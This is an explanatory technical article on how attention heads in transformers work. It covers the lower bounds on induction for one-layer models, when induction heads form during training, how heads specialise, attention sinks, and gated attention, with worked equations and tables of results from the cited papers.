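In a one-layer model without MLP layers, information from an earlier token reaches the prediction through exactly one head. Elhage and colleagues showed that such a model is the sum of two simple parts. The embedding and the output matrix together predict the next token from the current one, and the heads add skip-trigrams, which are patterns of the form "A … B C" where an earlier token A and the current token B change the probability of C. For example, if "keep" appeared earlier and the current token is "in", "mind" becomes more likely.

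Each head stores its skip-trigrams in two separate tables. The QK circuit determines how much B attends to A, and the OV circuit determines how A, once attended to, changes the score of C. Neither table contains all three tokens. A head that learns "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" therefore also raises the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". A second head could separate the two phrases, but this would use up another head.

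One-layer models do a lot of crude copying. In one such model, 10 of the 12 heads mainly copied, according to the eigenvalue test. They raised the probability of earlier tokens that could plausibly follow the current one. Sometimes this comes close to induction. For example, tokenisers often keep " Ralph" whole after a space but split it into "R" and "alph" elsewhere, and some heads attend from "R" back to " Ralph" and predict "alph". But the model has to learn each of these cases from its training data.

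True induction fails because a one-layer head cannot take an earlier token's neighbour into account. Compare two texts:

- Mira Lund met Ola Berg. Mira
- Ola Lund met Mira Berg. Mira

The right continuation is "Lund" in the first text and "Berg" in the second. Both texts have "Lund" and "Berg" at the same positions and end with the same token. A one-layer head therefore gives each surname the same score in both texts, so the ratio between their weights stays the same. The texts differ only in the positions of "Mira" and "Ola", and the head can't connect either name with the surname beside it.

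### The lower bound for one layer

In principle, the heads could get around this by packing the whole text, positions included, into the vector at the last position, where a powerful enough MLP layer could search it. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved that this takes a very large attention layer. If a one-layer transformer with $h$ heads, $m$ dimensions and $p$ bits per number solves the task on every text of length $n$, then the product $hmp$ must grow at least in proportion to $n$. The theorem allows any computation after the attention layer, so a more powerful MLP layer can't avoid this requirement. It also lets queries, keys and values be arbitrary functions of a token and its position.

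The proof turns the transformer into a way of sending messages. Alice has a string of $k$ bits, Bob has a number between 1 and $k$, and Bob must work out the bit at that position from a single message from Alice. She has to send at least $k$ bits, because with fewer, two different strings would produce the same message, and Bob would get the bit wrong for one of them at any position where they differ.

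Now they build a text together. Alice's bits take every second position. In front of each bit Bob puts a 0, except in front of the one he wants, where he puts a question mark, and a final question mark ends the text. If Alice has 1, 0, 1 and Bob wants the second bit, the text is

$$0\;\mathbf{1}\;\;?\;\mathbf{0}\;\;0\;\mathbf{1}\;\;?$$

with Alice's bits in bold. The induction task at the last position is to return what followed the earlier question mark, which is exactly the bit Bob wants.

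A head's output at the last position is a weighted average. With $w_j$ for the exponential of the score of position $j$, and $v_j$ for its value, it splits into Alice's share and Bob's:

$$\frac{\sum_{\text{Alice}} w_j v_j + \sum_{\text{Bob}} w_j v_j}{\sum_{\text{Alice}} w_j + \sum_{\text{Bob}} w_j}$$

(The final question mark, which both know, counts towards Bob's share.) Alice can work out her two sums alone, because the query always comes from a question mark and each key and value depends only on the token at its own position. She sends Bob the average of her values, which is $m$ numbers, and the logarithm of her total weight. Bob adds his share, runs the rest of the transformer and reads off the answer. For all heads together the message takes $Chmp$ bits, where $C$ is a constant. Since it must contain at least $k = (n-1)/2$ bits,

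$$hmp \ge \frac{n-1}{2C}$$

The argument does not hold for two layers. In the first layer, a previous-token head can copy the symbol Bob put before each of Alice's positions into the residual stream at that position. Alice can then no longer compute her sums for the second layer without Bob.

Sanford and colleagues cite two-layer constructions with a fixed number of heads and dimensions. Only the bits per number grow, in proportion to $\log n$, as long as the vocabulary is no larger than the text is long. Doubling the text doubles the minimum size for one layer but adds only a constant number of bits per number for two. *How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that two layers with one head each and no MLP layers are enough for basic induction. According to *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025), two layers are also enough when the match has to cover any fixed number of preceding tokens.

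At ordinary sizes, though, the theorem rules out little. A single layer with twelve heads, 768 dimensions and 16-bit numbers has $hmp = 147{,}456$, far more than the bound would require for a text of a thousand tokens unless $C$ were tiny. Such a layer might be able to do induction by packing and searching, but in practice it doesn't seem to learn this. Sanford and colleagues mention experiments by Bietti and others in which two-layer transformers learned an induction task and one-layer ones were hard to train on it. The bound shows how much smaller the two-layer solution is, and these experiments suggest that training also finds it much more easily.

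### The jump during training

In 2022, Olsson and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic followed 34 transformers through training to find out when induction heads form. They also asked whether these heads cause in-context learning, which they defined as a model predicting tokens better the more text it has already read. They measured in-context learning as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text.

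This difference hardly grew at first and then jumped. In the main series of models, which went up to 13 billion parameters, it rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens and then stayed there. (A gain of 0.4 nats means the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times the probability, as a geometric average.) Induction heads appeared in the same window, and the loss curve showed a visible bump. A one-layer model had no bump, no induction heads and little in-context learning.

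The predictions that changed also fit with induction. On the opening of a Harry Potter novel, models became much better at finishing "Dursleys" when the name had already appeared. They became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Still, two things that appear together may have a common cause. "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" suggests that the cause may be models learning at this point to compose heads in general, which would make several mechanisms possible, including induction heads. The timing is also weaker evidence for the largest models, which had only 14 or 15 snapshots across the whole training run, than for the small models, which had 200 each.

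To go beyond correlation, they changed the architecture. In the "smeared key" design, each head has one extra learned number $\alpha$, which mixes the key at every position with the key before it:

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\, k_j + (1 - \sigma(\alpha))\, k_{j-1}$$

Here $\sigma$ maps $\alpha$ to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose training sets $\sigma(\alpha)$ to 0.1, and a query for "Mira" scores 6 against the original key for "Mira" and 0 against all others. After mixing, "Lund" scores 5.4, because nine tenths of its key come from the "Mira" before it, while each "Mira" scores only 0.6. Mixing leaves the values unchanged, so the head still copies "Lund". A single layer can therefore do induction, because the mixed keys carry the information about the previous token that a previous-token head otherwise has to provide.

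One-layer models with smeared keys went through the jump, which ordinary one-layer models never do, and two-layer models with smeared keys went through it earlier than unmodified ones. This is the most direct evidence that architecture controls whether and when the unit forms. It shows that making keys depend on the previous token is enough for the jump, but it comes from one training run per model and only from models with one or two layers. Larger models could also have other mechanisms.

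### Removing the heads

The causal evidence on trained models comes from ablations of small models with up to six layers. In the models without MLP layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning, from the beginning of the jump to the end of training. Olsson and colleagues conclude that induction heads are the main mechanism for in-context learning in these models. They call the evidence only suggestive for models with MLP layers, because an MLP layer may depend on several heads at once or malfunction when one is removed. In their six-layer model with MLP layers, removing one of the induction heads increased in-context learning.

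Their method also misses how previous-token heads, the other half of the circuit, contribute to induction. When they removed a head, they kept the attention patterns of all later heads unchanged. A previous-token head contributes by shaping a later head's attention pattern, so its contribution remained even after the head was removed. A low score for such a head in these experiments therefore doesn't mean that the circuit could work without it.

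They ran no ablations on the large models because this would have taken too much compute. They observed that induction heads form in these models during the same period of training in which in-context learning improves, and that some heads that pass the test on random tokens also match looser patterns, such as a word and its translation. This supports a role for induction heads in large models, but it doesn't show that induction heads account for most of the in-context learning. Later experiments test that more directly.

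### Why the data matter

A circuit that copies what followed a token last time reduces the loss only if the training texts repeat themselves. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) varied the amount of repetition by changing how many tokens the model could process at once. They trained two-layer models with eight heads per layer on a billion tokens of English web text. No induction heads formed when the model could process only 16 tokens or fewer.

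Short contexts contain fewer repeated pairs, but they also differ from long ones in other ways. The researchers therefore kept the context length and batch size fixed and varied the share of training passages in which a pair of adjacent tokens occurred more than once. Induction heads became stronger as this share rose, and none formed when it was 30%. For induction heads to form, pairs must recur often enough and, as experiments with artificial data showed, the same second token must reliably follow the first.

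Tom Lieberum, another commenter on the 2022 paper, found that models easily learned induction from artificial data with contexts of only four tokens. A short context therefore doesn't itself prevent models from learning induction, but natural text doesn't contain enough repetition in so few tokens.

Timing follows a simple rule in these experiments. Aoyama and colleagues fitted the number of training updates before induction heads emerge as

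$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\, C^{0.62}}$$

where $B$ is the number of texts per update and $C$ the context length. Doubling the context length cuts the number of updates by about a third, although the model reads about 30% more tokens in total before the heads appear. Model size made no significant difference, from 50 million to 7 billion parameters. Once a model has the layers it needs, additional capacity apparently doesn't bring the circuit forward.

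Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, estimated how strongly each training text pushed a given head towards its function. They then retrained models of 14 to 160 million parameters after removing or duplicating the most influential texts, which made up at most 10% of the total. Removing these texts delayed the formation of induction heads and previous-token heads, and duplicating them sped it up. Doing the same with random texts had little effect. The influential texts were highly repetitive, such as XML files, LaTeX source and a meaningless string of letters repeated over and over.

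Yet the heads ended up about equally strong either way, and induction scores still rose when the researchers blocked learning from a random 95% of the texts. Repetitive files affect how quickly the heads form, but no special set of documents is necessary, because copying also helps predict ordinary text.

Neither depth nor repetition in the training text is enough alone to produce induction heads. Olsson and colleagues trained their small models on the same texts in the same order, but the one-layer models formed induction heads only when given smeared keys, which mix each token's key with the previous token's. The two-layer models of Aoyama and colleagues could compose heads from the start, but formed no induction heads when repetition was too rare. Composition lets a small model form the circuit, which repetition makes useful for prediction. These conditions don't determine which heads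 take on the two jobs, or even in which layers. In the small attention-only models of 2022, the induction heads formed in the last layer, whereas in models with 24 and 40 layers, most formed in the first half of the network.

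## How training makes interchangeable heads differ

Before training, the heads in a layer are interchangeable and differ only in their random weights. Two heads that started with exactly the same weights would normally stay identical, because they would affect the loss in the same way and so receive the same gradient at every step. Random starting weights prevent this, but the initial differences are tiny and unrelated to language, so something in training has to amplify them into different functions.

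### A task with one informative token

Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, study this process in a model simple enough to solve. It is called the single-location model. Each input is a sequence of $L$ tokens, and each token is a vector of $D$ random numbers. One token, at a random position, also carries a signal, and the attention layer has to return that token. The signal is a combination of a few hidden directions $k^*_1, \dots, k^*_F$, which are the same in every sequence:

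$$\hat{k} = \theta_1 k^*_1 + \dots + \theta_F k^*_F$$

The amounts $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_F$ change from one sequence to the next.

Each head consists of a single learned vector $k_h$. It scores each token by its dot product with $k_h$, applies a softmax to the scores and averages the tokens with the resulting weights. The layer takes the plain average of its heads' outputs. The heads are called rank-one because each can score tokens along only one direction. Their query doesn't depend on the text, and they copy tokens unchanged.

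When $D$ is large, random tokens are almost perpendicular to one another and about equally long. The squared error then depends only on the attention weights. If $a_j$ is the weight on token $j$, averaged over the heads, and $\epsilon$ is the informative position, the error is the expected value of

$$(1 - a_\epsilon)^2 + \sum_{j \neq \epsilon} a_j^2$$

Suppose there are five tokens, two heads and one hidden direction, whose sign flips at random between sequences. A head that gives the informative token a high score when the sign is positive gives it a low score when the sign is negative. The table leaves out the noise and uses scores of 3 and −3 for the informative token and 0 for all others.

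| What the two heads look for | Average weight on the informative token | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.20 in every sequence | 0.80 |
| Both look for the positive sign | 0.83 or 0.01, depending on the sign | 0.63 |
| One looks for each sign | 0.42 in every sequence | 0.42 |

Averaged over many sequences, the identical heads put as much weight on the informative token as the opposite heads do. But in half of the sequences the identical heads give it almost no weight, and squared error penalizes large errors disproportionately. The loss is therefore lower when the heads differ.

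### How a small difference grows

Let $m_1$ and $m_2$ be the overlaps of the two heads with the hidden direction. Write $s$ for their average and $d$ for half their difference, so identical heads have $d = 0$ and opposite heads have $s = 0$. Sagitova and colleagues expand the loss for small overlaps. For two heads, five tokens and a signal of variance 2, with the noise included, the expansion works out to

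$$\mathcal{E} \approx 0.8 + 0.032\, s^2 - 0.192\, d^2$$

Anything the heads have in common raises the loss here, and any difference between them lowers it. The noise is part of the reason. Identical heads respond to it in the same way, whereas the responses of opposite heads largely cancel. Gradient descent therefore shrinks $s$ and increases $d$ exponentially:

$$d(\tau) = d(0)\, e^{0.192\, \tau}$$

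Time $\tau$ is the number of training steps multiplied by the learning rate. A random starting vector overlaps with any given direction by roughly $1/\sqrt{D}$, which is 0.01 for 10,000 dimensions. The overlap takes 12 units of time to grow from 0.01 to 0.1. With a million dimensions, it starts at about 0.001 and takes 24 units to reach 0.1. The loss has fallen by only 0.00002 at $d = 0.01$ and by 0.002 at $d = 0.1$, so a loss curve can look flat for a long time while the heads are already separating, and then drop.

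The expansion holds only near the start and assumes small initial weights. In simulations, Sagitova and colleagues found the same pattern with larger ones.

### Signals in sequence

If part of the signal is the same in every sequence, all the heads learn that part first and at the same time, because they don't need to differ to detect it. This takes a number of training sequences roughly proportional to $D$, while separating the heads takes on the order of $D \log D$ sequences. In a simulation with 10,000 dimensions, two heads began to align with the constant part after about one unit of time. They took about ten units to begin aligning with a part that flips its sign.

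If several hidden directions vary by different amounts, the heads learn them one after another, from strongest to weakest. They learn directions of equal strength at the same time. Sagitova and colleagues prove this order for the beginning of the separation. For the later stages, they rely on informal arguments and on solving the equations numerically. They also conjecture that the moment of separation becomes perfectly sharp as $D$ grows.

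With two hidden directions and four heads, each head learns to detect one of the four combinations of signs rather than a single direction. With three directions and eight heads, the heads cover all eight combinations. Even on the same data, this division of labour depends on the softmax. Sagitova and colleagues also tried a version in which all heads share one normalisation, so that a head with high scores reduces the weight of the others. Those heads tended to align with single directions. In a similar task with images of handwritten digits, ordinary softmax heads learned blends of several digits, while heads with the shared normalisation learned clearly distinct digits.

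The random start can also put too many heads on one side of a direction. In the simulations, the extra heads could still move across later, so the final split was even. The random start determines which heads end up on each side, but has less influence on how many do.

*In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) analyses two heads in another solvable task, inferring a linear rule from examples in the input. The heads start with small values of equal size and opposite sign, so the analysis assumes an initial difference and follows how it develops. Sagitova and colleagues note that surplus heads do almost no harm in that kind of task, but keep adding noise in their own single-location model because an ordinary softmax head must always attend to something.

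### How much data specialisation needs

Sagitova and colleagues use new sequences at every step, so longer training also means more data. Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Attention Head Specialization*, separate training length from the amount of data. They keep the single-location model but give it a fixed set of $N$ sequences, and they study the weights that minimise the training loss plus a penalty on large weights. They examine how these weights change with $\alpha = N/D$, the number of sequences per dimension.

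The calculation is short when the penalty is strong and the signal has no constant part. Let $C$ measure how steeply the loss falls as the heads begin to separate, so that an overlap of size $m$ lowers it by $\tfrac{1}{2} C m^2$. The data count $\alpha$ times, and the penalty adds $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda m^2$, where $\lambda$ is its strength. The total changes by

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\lambda - \alpha C)\, m^2$$

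When $\alpha$ is below $\lambda / C$, any overlap makes the total worse, and the heads learn nothing about the signal. Above $\lambda / C$, specialised heads are better. The waiting time in online learning is also proportional to $1/C$. In the example with one flipping direction, $C$ is proportional to the variance of the signal, so halving the variance doubles both the data and the time needed.

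Catteau and colleagues call the change at this threshold a phase transition. At the threshold, the heads' overlap with the signal starts to grow from zero, and the error curve has a kink. Strictly speaking, the kink exists only in the limit of infinitely many dimensions and sequences.

They find up to three phases when two heads can learn a constant direction and a flipping one. When data are scarce, both heads are the same and detect only the constant direction. With enough data, each head specialises in one sign of the flipping direction. If the penalty is weak, there is a phase in between, where the heads have learned nothing about the flipping direction and differ only because they fit different noise in the training set. Two heads with visibly different attention patterns may therefore have no useful division of labour. In part of this range, fitting noise also means the heads need more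 data to find the flipping direction.

When several directions vary by different amounts, each has its own threshold, and the weaker ones need more data. This order is a property of the best solution for a given dataset, so it doesn't depend on the path training takes. If no part of the signal is constant, adding training data at first raises the error on new sequences, because below the first threshold the added data only give the heads noise to fit.

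These predictions rest on the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that describes the typical best solution by considering many copies of the same system with the same training data. Catteau and colleagues assume replica symmetry, which means roughly that every pair of copies is equally similar. Mathematicians have proved this for losses with a single valley, but the loss here can have several. When they trained layers with 2,000 to 6,000 dimensions from random starting points, Catteau and colleagues found that the results matched the predictions. They caution that the assumption needs most scrutiny when the penalty is weak, which is also when the noise-fitting phase occurs.

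The model leaves out most of a transformer, including the residual stream and MLP layers, and has only one layer. Its tokens are unrelated apart from the signal, whereas real words depend on their neighbours. A real head can also compare many directions at once.

### A test on English text

Catteau and colleagues also looked for a data threshold in a small version of BERT, which learns to fill in masked words and can attend in both directions. It has four layers of eight heads. They trained it from scratch on datasets of 1,000 to 60,000 sequences from books and Wikipedia, each 128 tokens long, and repeated this with five random seeds. Every run had 10,000 steps of 256 sequences, so a run on the smallest dataset went through its data 2,560 times and a run on the largest about 43 times. The researchers evaluated each run at the point where it best predicted masked words in separate validation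 text, which limits the effect of overfitting.

They then checked whether any head had learned syntax. In a dependency analysis, each word has a parent. In "The dog barked", for example, "dog" is the parent of "The", and "barked" is the parent of "dog". For each head, they took the word with the strongest attention link to a given word as the head's guess at the parent. The unlabelled attachment score is the share of correct guesses by the best head:

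$$\text{UAS} = \max_{\text{layer, head, direction}} \frac{\text{words whose parent the head picks out}}{\text{all words with a parent}}$$

The test set consisted of 1,000 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. The score rose sharply over a limited range of dataset sizes, and the loss changed abruptly in the same range. On large datasets, the score also jumped during training, whereas models trained on little data overfitted early. The sharp rise across dataset sizes appeared at every learning rate tested, from half to four times the usual one. When training stops early, the dataset size at which the rise happens can depend on the learning rate.

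This supports the idea that a head needs a minimum amount of data to learn syntax. It is weaker evidence that different heads take on different jobs, because the score uses only the best head and would rise even if all the others stayed the same. Catteau and colleagues also measured the four most frequent syntactic relations separately, allowing a different head for each. All four appeared at about the same dataset size, so the experiment didn't show weaker features arriving later. They did find a sequence in an artificial task where the next token depended on three groups of earlier positions of unequal importance. Transformers trained on larger datasets used more of the groups.

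### Watching heads diverge

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, followed all 16 heads of a small language model through 50,000 training steps. The model has two attention layers, no MLP layers and about 3 million parameters. They measured how tightly the loss constrains each head's weights, which let them compare heads without first knowing what each one does.

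Freeze all the other weights, and let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of nearby settings of this head's weights for which the loss stays within $\varepsilon$ of its current value. The refined local learning coefficient describes how fast this volume shrinks:

$$-\lim_{\varepsilon \to 0} \log_2 \frac{V(\varepsilon/2)}{V(\varepsilon)}$$

Suppose a head has two weights, and moving them by $w_1$ and $w_2$ raises the loss by $w_1^2 + w_2^2$. The settings that raise the loss by at most $\varepsilon$ form a disc with an area of $\pi\varepsilon$. Halving $\varepsilon$ halves the area, so the coefficient is 1. If the loss rises only by $w_1^2$, these settings form a strip with a width of $2\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, and the coefficient is ½. A weight that can change without affecting the loss adds nothing to the coefficient. A higher coefficient thus means that the head's weights must contain more information.

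In a real model, Wang and colleagues estimate the coefficient by moving the weights at random and averaging the rise in loss. The justification for this estimate assumes that the model is at a minimum of the loss, which is unlikely midway through training. They trust the ranking of the heads more than the estimated values.

The heads' coefficient curves were similar at the beginning of training and then separated. Clustering the curves by shape alone largely sorted the heads by function. In the second layer, the two induction heads were separate from six heads that mostly store common word sequences, with or without gaps. The induction heads ended with lower coefficients, which makes sense because a copying rule takes less information to specify than a long list of phrases.

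Wang and colleagues also measured the coefficient on computer code. The two induction heads had almost the same value on the general training data, but one had a clearly higher value on code. When they ablated that head, the predictions that worsened most tended to involve repeated punctuation and special characters. So the two heads performed the same basic function but had partly specialized by type of text.

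Some heads changed function during training. After 8,500 steps, one first-layer head was storing its own set of word sequences. By the end of training, removing it mainly hurt the prediction of closing brackets, which a second-layer head also specialised in. Further experiments suggest that the first-layer head had started to supply information to the second-layer one.

The researchers trained the model three more times with different random seeds. The table shows which of the eight heads in a layer, numbered from 0 to 7, took on each job.

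| Run | Current-token head (first layer) | Previous-token heads (first layer) | Induction heads (second layer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 and 4 | 6 and 7 |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 6 | 0 and 3 | 1 and 3 |

Every run produced the same kinds of heads, but in different places. Even the number of heads performing each function varied, although the architecture and the data were the same. Four runs of a very small model are too few to estimate how often each outcome occurs.

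### When heads form in larger models

In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) looked for the same kinds of heads in saved checkpoints of three models with about a billion active parameters each. Pythia and OLMo are ordinary transformers. OLMoE replaces each MLP layer with 64 alternatives and sends every token through eight of them. Xu gave the models sequences of random tokens in which a pair recurs, and counted a head as an induction head if it attended to the right position at least 50 times as strongly as to a typical other position.

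The table also includes sink heads, which mainly attend to the first token and take little information from it.

| | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 128 | 256 | 256 |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 3,048 billion | 5,117 billion |
| Three or more induction heads by | 6 billion | 23 billion | 20 billion |
| Half of all heads are sink heads by | 300 billion | 264 billion | 419 billion |
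| Induction heads at the end | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Induction heads appeared within the first 2% of training in all three models. The measured times are upper limits, because few checkpoints exist from early in training and OLMoE's first one is at 20 billion tokens. Most sink heads appeared much later, so the abrupt change that produces induction heads does not determine what the other heads will do.

Few heads pass the test for induction. A companion paper by Xu, *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), finds eight or nine strong previous-token heads in each of the same models, even with a stricter threshold. By the end of training, 58–81% of all heads were sink heads. Sink heads may do other things on other text, but most heads didn't specialize in one of these simple copying or matching patterns.

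The set of induction heads also changed during training. Xu compared the first set in each model with the final set and found that, of all the heads in either set, only about a third were in both. In OLMo, this was because new heads joined the set, and none left. In Pythia and OLMoE, strong induction heads lost the pattern. OLMoE's two strongest early ones fell from more than 150 times the baseline to 3 times or less.

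Ablation shows that some heads still contribute to accuracy on the induction test after losing the induction pattern, while others do not. Early in Pythia's training, removing three heads that later lost the pattern lowered accuracy by 10.2 percentage points. By the end of training, all three had become sink heads, and removing them made no difference. One of OLMoE's former induction heads had instead begun to attend to the earlier copy of the current token. Removing it still lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, a large part of the model's final accuracy of only 4–5% on this artificial test.

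According to Xu, this is because finding the earlier copy is a step in induction. But the known form of induction that starts this way needs position information in the residual stream, which OLMoE's rotary encoding doesn't add. The ablation shows the head still matters for the test, but it's unclear how it contributes.

Xu studied only one training run per model, so the particular heads that started or stopped performing induction would probably differ in another run. Still, the set of induction heads changed during training while each model's architecture stayed the same. The architecture determines how many heads are available and, through details such as the softmax, which divisions of labour are easy to learn. The data and the length of training determine which functions heads take on and how many heads do so, and small random differences at the start of training help determine which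 head takes on which function.

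## How details of the attention design change what heads do

In the three models that Xu followed through training, 58–81% of heads ended up attending mainly to the first token of the text. This is odd, because that token is rarely informative. The usual explanation is that the softmax forces every head to attend to something. If that is right, changing the normalisation should change what heads do. Researchers have tested this, and have also studied heads that share keys and values and heads that each have a reserved part of the residual stream.

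### A weight of one that has to go somewhere

Suppose a head can attend to five tokens, none of which matches its query. If all five scores are 0, each token gets a weight of 0.2, and the head adds the average of five irrelevant values to the residual stream. If the first token's score is 8 instead, that token gets a weight of $e^8/(e^8 + 4) \approx 0.999$. If its value is also close to zero, the head's output nearly vanishes. A position that receives a lot of attention this way but contributes little information is called an attention sink.

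The head can still act when there is something to fetch. If one of the other tokens scores 12, it gets a weight of 0.98 and the sink drops to 0.02. Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, write this as a gate. With $a_i$ for the weight that position $i$ gives to the sink, and a sink value of about zero, the output is

$$\text{head}(x)_i \approx (1 - a_i)\sum_{j \neq \text{sink}} \tilde{A}_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

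where the weights $\tilde{A}_{ij}$ are an ordinary softmax over the remaining tokens. The factor $1 - a_i$ is 0.001 without a match and 0.98 with one.

The sink's value has to be small for the head to output almost nothing, because the other tokens get too little weight to cancel it. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) proves that a head that puts all its weight on one token has zero output only if that token's value is zero. At a weight of 0.999, the other tokens would need values about a thousand times as large to cancel the sink's.

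Trained models fit this account. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) reports that in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the first token has much shorter value vectors than other tokens, and a key that points in nearly the same direction as later tokens' queries. When Fu and colleagues set the first token's value to zero in trained models, performance barely changed.

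A head can therefore be a sink head at one position and do useful work at another. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026) trained two-layer transformers on an induction task and found induction heads that acted as sinks wherever the text was random, with nothing to match. Xu's count of sink heads thus measures how often heads are idle on the test text, not how many have no function.

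The first token is a convenient sink because every later position can attend to it, but the softmax does not determine which token becomes the sink. Gu and colleagues moved the sink by changing the training data. When they replaced the first two tokens of every training text with random ones, 14% of heads had a sink on the second token and 2% on the first. When they put one fixed token in the second or third position of every text, the sink moved to that position.

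Repeating a single token throughout the input can also make the attention sink disappear. In the Llama and Mistral models tested, the share of heads with a sink on the first token fell from over 90% to zero. These models use rotary encoding, so identical tokens produce identical vectors at every position, and nothing distinguishes the first one. GPT-2 adds position vectors to the residual stream, and 62% of the heads in a large version of GPT-2 kept their sink.

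### Changing the normalisation

To see which part of the design produces sinks, Gu and colleagues trained a series of small language models, with about 60 million non-embedding parameters, on 5 billion tokens each. They counted a head as having a sink if it gave the first token more than 30% of its attention on average.

One change gave every head a learned key that it can attend to like a token but whose value is always zero. Another replaced the exponential with a sigmoid, which turns each score into a number between 0 and 1. One version of the sigmoid models divides these numbers by their sum, and the other doesn't.

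| Attention | Heads with a sink on the first token | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 18.18% | 3.73 |
| Softmax with an extra key whose value is zero | 0.00% | 3.72 |
| Softmax with a learned vector added to the output | 17.53% | 3.73 |
| Sigmoid, divided by the sum | 30.24% | 3.74 |
| Sigmoid, not divided | 0.44% | 3.70 |

The two sigmoid rows differ only in whether the weights are divided by their sum, so they are the clearest evidence that sinks come from requiring weights to sum to one. Gu and colleagues rescaled the undivided version's weights after training to make the shares comparable. At a billion parameters, 45.11% of heads had a sink with softmax, compared with 2.46% with the undivided sigmoid. The sigmoid model's loss was slightly higher at that size, at 3.10 against 3.07, so the advantage it had in small models did not carry over.

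In the model with the extra key, 73% of heads used that key as a sink, far more than used the first token in the ordinary model. Gu and colleagues then gave the key a fixed nonzero value vector. When that vector had a length of 20 in one direction, only 1.5% of heads still used the extra key as a sink, and 26% had a sink on the first token again. Training therefore moves the sink to whichever position makes it easiest for a head to output almost nothing.

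*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) considers a task that requires attention only at a trigger token, and proves that any softmax model that solves it well must attend strongly to a sink at all other positions. In the paper's experiment, a single softmax head put nearly all its weight on the first position whenever there was no trigger. A head with ReLU attention, which sets negative scores to zero and doesn't make the weights sum to one, solved the task about equally well with almost no weight there.

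Still, the normalisation alone doesn't determine how many sinks appear. When Gu and colleagues increased weight decay, a penalty on large weights, from zero to 0.5, the share of heads with a sink rose from 15% to 41%. Sinks disappeared when their models had too little training data. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) accepts that sinks let heads do nothing, but notes that researchers haven't yet explained how high scores and small values reinforce each other during training.

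### Learned sink terms

A designer can give heads a way to abstain by adding one to the softmax denominator:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{1 + \sum_{k} e^{s_{ik}}}$$

If all five scores in the first example are −8, the weights now add up to $5e^{-8}/(1 + 5e^{-8}) \approx 0.0017$, so the head outputs almost nothing without needing a token to attend to. The 1 added to the denominator acts like a sixth token with a score of 0 and a value vector of zero.

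GPT-OSS, OpenAI's family of open-weight models, uses a learned version of the softmax with an extra one in its denominator. According to *Heads of Security* (2026), each head has its own learned score $b$, which enters the softmax along with the tokens' scores. The model discards the share of the weight that goes to $b$ and doesn't scale up the rest. The extra term in the denominator is therefore $e^b$ instead of one, and training sets each head's threshold.

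*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that this is the same as multiplying an ordinary softmax by a gate. Write $Z$ for the sum of the exponentials of the scores. Then

$$\frac{e^{s_j}}{Z + e^b} = \frac{e^{s_j}}{Z} \cdot \frac{Z}{Z + e^b} = \frac{e^{s_j}}{Z} \cdot \sigma(\ln Z - b)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. The gate depends on the scores only through their total, so it can't tell one strong match from many weak ones. With a thousand tokens at −8 instead of five, the total weight in the example rises from 0.0017 to 0.25. The scores would have to fall to about −13.3 to silence the head again.

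With a separate sink term, the QK circuit also no longer has to direct attention to a sink token. When the first token is the sink, queries have to point towards its key by default, and the keys of other tokens have to point elsewhere. Fu and colleagues plotted queries and keys in two dimensions and saw these two clusters in ordinary models, but a more even spread in models with sink terms or gates. They argue that the clusters leave less room for distinguishing between tokens, especially in long texts. The plots suggest this but don't test it, because the models differ in many other ways.

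### Gates on the output

*Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) puts the gate after the softmax and computes it from $x_i$, the residual stream at the querying position. In the simplest form, each head has a learned vector $w$ and multiplies its output by $\sigma(w^\top x_i)$. A finer version has a separate gate for each of the head's 128 coordinates.

They trained versions of a 15-billion-parameter model, each on 400 billion tokens. The model has 32 heads per layer and uses about 2.5 billion parameters for each token. The table gives perplexity, the exponential of the average loss.

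| Change to the attention layer | Added parameters | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6.026 |
| 48 heads instead of 32 | 201 million | 5.953 |
| One gate per head | 1.6 million | 5.792 |
| One gate per coordinate of each head | 201 million | 5.761 |
| One set of coordinate gates for all heads | 201 million | 5.801 |
| Gates after the heads' outputs are added together | 100 million | 6.017 |

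Qiu and colleagues found that gating the 32 existing heads helped much more than adding 16 new ones. A gate applied after the heads' outputs were mixed together had almost no effect. They conclude that each head needs its own gate, and the benchmark scores mostly support this, but the difference between separate and shared gates is small and may partly reflect chance.

Adding gates cut the average share of attention that heads gave the first token from 46.7% in the baseline model to 4.8%. In layer 21, where this attention sink was especially strong, the share fell from 83% to 4%. A closed gate makes the sink unnecessary because it blocks an idle head's output. The head's softmax weights still sum to one, so it still attends to some tokens, but their information never reaches the residual stream. Anyone who reads attention patterns in a gated model therefore has to check the gates as well.

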